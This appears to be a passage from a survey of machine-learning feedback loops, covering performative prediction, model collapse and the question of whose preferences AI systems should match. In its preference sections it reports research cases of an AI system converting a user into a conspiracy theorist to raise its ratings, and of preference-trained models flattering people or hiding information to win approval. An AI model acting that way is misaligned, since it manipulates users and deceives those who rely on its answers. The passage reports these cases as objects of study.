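Another of their examples, a biased coin, shows that a stable point need not be good. For the bank, suppose there are two equally large groups of borrowers, and 70% of one and 30% of the other would default if the bank's predictions had no influence. The bank predicts rates of ½ + θ and ½ − θ, and acting on these predictions raises the first group's real rate by 0.2θ and lowers the second's by the same amount. If the bank starts by predicting 70% and 30%, the real rates become 74% and 26%. Retraining on these rates moves them to 74.8% and 25.2%, and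 repeated retraining settles at 75% and 25%. The predictions are then exactly right, but five more people in every hundred in the first group default than would have without them.

The performatively optimal model is worse for that group. It predicts 83% and 17%, while the real rates are 77% and 23%. Its average squared error is lower, at 0.183 compared with 0.188 for the stable model, because more extreme default rates are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when the model's influence is weak. But both definitions depend only on a model's loss, not on what happens to the people.

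The same can happen with coverage. Suppose people in danger keep texting the advice line only if its software handles their messages properly, and the software does so only if the simulator used to test it produced some D's. A simulator with Q(D) = 0.1% is stable. So is a simulator that never produces D, because people in danger then stop texting and the new data contain no D's. Each has perfect coverage of the population it produces. The second has the lower log loss, 0.353 instead of 0.361, because messages are more predictable when none of them reports danger. The condition for a unique stable point fails here because a tiny change in Q(D) can greatly change who sends messages.

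The theorem also rests on assumptions that rarely hold for simulators of people. It requires a loss with a minimum curvature, which neural networks generally don't have. It also assumes that the same model always produces the same population, so people can't remember earlier models or gradually lose trust. With finite samples, the number of examples needed per round can grow exponentially with the number of features. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit records but simulated borrowers' reactions.

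### Training on the model's own output

Publishing or storing a model's output also changes the data available to later models. Suppose the organisation fits a table of four frequencies to 1,000 real messages, generates 1,000 messages from it, fits a new table to those, and so on. Once a dataset contains no D, every later model gives D a probability of zero. The chance that D has disappeared rises from 37% in the real dataset to 73% by the fifth dataset and 84% by the tenth. If many organisations did this, the average frequency of D across them would stay at 0.1%, but only because the few that still produced D after ten rounds would produce it about six times too often.

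Only new data from people can bring D back. If a tenth of each dataset is fresh, each round includes 100 real messages, and the chance that they contain a D is about 10%.

Shumailov and colleagues described this problem, known as *model collapse*, in *Nature* in 2024. According to the summary in *Technohybridism* (2026), they found that indiscriminate training on model output makes the tails of the original distribution disappear. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports proofs that if model output replaces all the data in each round, the variance shrinks towards zero, whatever the model's capacity. For example, if a developer repeatedly fits a bell curve to 100 draws from the previous curve, the average variance falls by 1% per round and is 37% of the original after 100 rounds. The paper also cites an argument that marginalised communities may be affected earlier,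 because their behaviour often lies in the parts of the distribution with the least data.

Unlimited data would not prevent collapse if the output is biased. *ForTIFAI* (2025) argues that generated text over-represents common outputs even when the model is perfect. A sampling temperature below 1 can cause this because it favours likely answers. Applying a temperature of 0.9 to the four kinds of message roughly halves the frequency of D in one round. After five rounds, D is about 100 times too rare, even if every model perfectly matches the output of the one before.

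The main reply is that developers do not usually throw away their old data. According to *Technohybridism*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported in 2024 that collapse can be avoided if model output is added to the real data instead of replacing it. In the advice line example, if the original 1,000 messages include one D and each round adds 1,000 generated messages, the original D is still among the 11,000 messages after ten rounds. At worst, D is 11 times too rare, but its frequency is not zero. But accumulation preserves last year's behaviour, so it does not help with E.

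A steady supply of fresh data protects against complete loss too, but it may not restore the right frequency. Suppose each round of training and sampling halves the frequency of D, and a tenth of the next dataset is real. If q is the model's frequency of D as a fraction of the true one, it settles where

q = ½ × (0.1 + 0.9q),

which gives q = 1/11. With half of each dataset real, D would still be three times too rare. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) finds a related effect in theory. Even with fresh data in every round, the error from cutting the generation process short is enough on its own to make a diffusion model drift away from its target. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes an earlier result that preventing collapse requires a non-negligible share of real data as well as a stable training process.

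A generator can also produce the right number of examples from a rare category but too few of the most typical ones. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) distinguish a rare category from this typical core in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*. They trained a series of image generators, each on real pictures of clothing and bags mixed with slightly altered output from the previous generator. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their correct share. Similarly, the advice line's simulator might keep producing the right number of messages that a classifier labels as D while the clearest reports of danger disappear.

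In a simpler experiment with points on a plane, Zhang and colleagues used 128 examples per round, of which 40 were fresh. The rare group made up 5% of the real data. When they added random noise to the generated examples, the group's core had lost more than half its correct share after six rounds in 26% of runs. When they concentrated noise with the same overall variance on a quarter of the generated examples, this happened in 52% of runs.

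Their main contribution is a way to forecast such losses without running every sequence of models. They measure how a model responds to different numbers of rare examples in a single round, then calculate how those numbers are likely to change over six rounds. For nine of ten types of model, the forecast risk was off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points. For the tenth, whose behaviour kept shifting from round to round, the average error was 16.4 points. None of these experiments used data about people.

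Results about closed loops may exaggerate the danger for models trained on public text, because people choose which model output to publish and keep. *Technohybridism* notes this selection but adds that models can change a community's language without retraining. When that happens, fresh human data are no longer an independent remedy. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) reports simulations in which feedback between people and language models made people's values and knowledge more uniform. It also found that conceptual diversity fell in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, around the release of new model versions. The paper calls this partial support for its hypothesis. The timing does not show that the models caused the change, since the mix of users or their reasons for using a chatbot may also have changed.

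### Which preferences to match

An assistant that influences people's preferences can come to match them without improving. If 60% of callers prefer formal replies and 40% prefer friendly ones, an assistant that writes only formal replies is at a total variation distance of 0.4 from their preferences. If callers then get used to formal replies until 95% prefer them, the distance falls to 0.05, although the assistant has not changed.

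Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask whose judgement should count in such cases. In one of their examples, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He dislikes the idea at first and would rate the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. The sum of his ratings becomes positive at the third exposure, so a system that maximises this sum over three or more exposures has an incentive to convert him.

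Using only Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the developer asked him, the system would keep him one and convert him back if he changed his mind. Asking him again later might not help, because he could confirm the preferences that the system had maintained. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that followed his original ambition would make him permanently unhappy.

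Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a weakness in each.

| Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences or leave the person unhappy |
| The person's as it would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people develop further, and can still reward influence |
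| The person's at each moment, with influence forbidden | Often allows only inaction |
| The person's now, ignoring the future | Can reward influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
| One privileged set of preferences | Someone has to choose the set, and it can still reward unwanted influence |
| Every possible set, each of which must rate the system at least as highly as inaction | May allow only inaction |

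Carroll and colleagues compare recommender systems that maximise clicks over time to the first objective, and the usual preference training of language models to the second. Under the second, a model may learn to win approval by flattering people or hiding information. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive answer to whose preferences should count, but they are cautiously optimistic because people often help others in acceptable ways without having settled the question.

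In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worry more about AI systems that follow today's values too closely. An assistant trained on the preferences of a society that accepted slavery would have reinforced those preferences. They therefore want AI systems to learn how moral values change, so that the systems can keep up with moral progress or anticipate it. To test this, they trained language models on texts from each of nine centuries and used the models as stand-ins for the people of the time. Depending on the task, an algorithm has to follow the changing values, predict later ones, or interact with the simulated people without holding back their moral development.

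Retraining on each century's preferences came first in three of the six comparisons, and a second-order extrapolation of past changes came first in the other three. A simpler extrapolation never came first. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and acknowledge that their models reflected historical trends only to a limited extent. Nearly all the texts were in English. The scores for prediction and interaction also give more weight to later centuries, which assumes that later values are better. That assumption is reasonable for the abolition of slavery but may not hold for every future change. The tests also reduce each century's values to 19 averages, so an algorithm could score well without representing people who disagreed with their contemporaries, including early opponents of slavery.

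In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself. Teachers and public health campaigns also shape what people want. They object that the last rule in Carroll and colleagues' table would often recommend doing nothing, and propose limits on influence instead. Under these limits, a system should not set a person's short-term wants against their deeper values, change their preferences too much or too fast, or make their factual beliefs less accurate. The person should still approve of the outcome at the end, and the system should keep their options open when it is unsure what they want.

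This proposal allows useful influence that a ban would prevent, such as helping someone overcome an addiction. But it is a conceptual framework without experiments, and Kanwal and Tran leave the size of each limit to later work. They also recognise that "no intervention" is a poor baseline when someone's existing preferences result from addiction or discrimination. Approval at the end has the same weakness as the second objective in the table, since a person may approve because the system changed them. The proposal therefore relies heavily on its limit on influence.

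That limit could miss some large changes because its formula compares a person's expected preferences with and without the system. If preferences are positions on a political scale, a system that is equally likely to move someone from 0 to −5 or to +5 leaves the expected position at 0, so the formula gives an influence of zero. The same calculation for a whole population would miss the effect of a system that split a moderate public into two opposing camps. Comparing the full distributions would detect the split.
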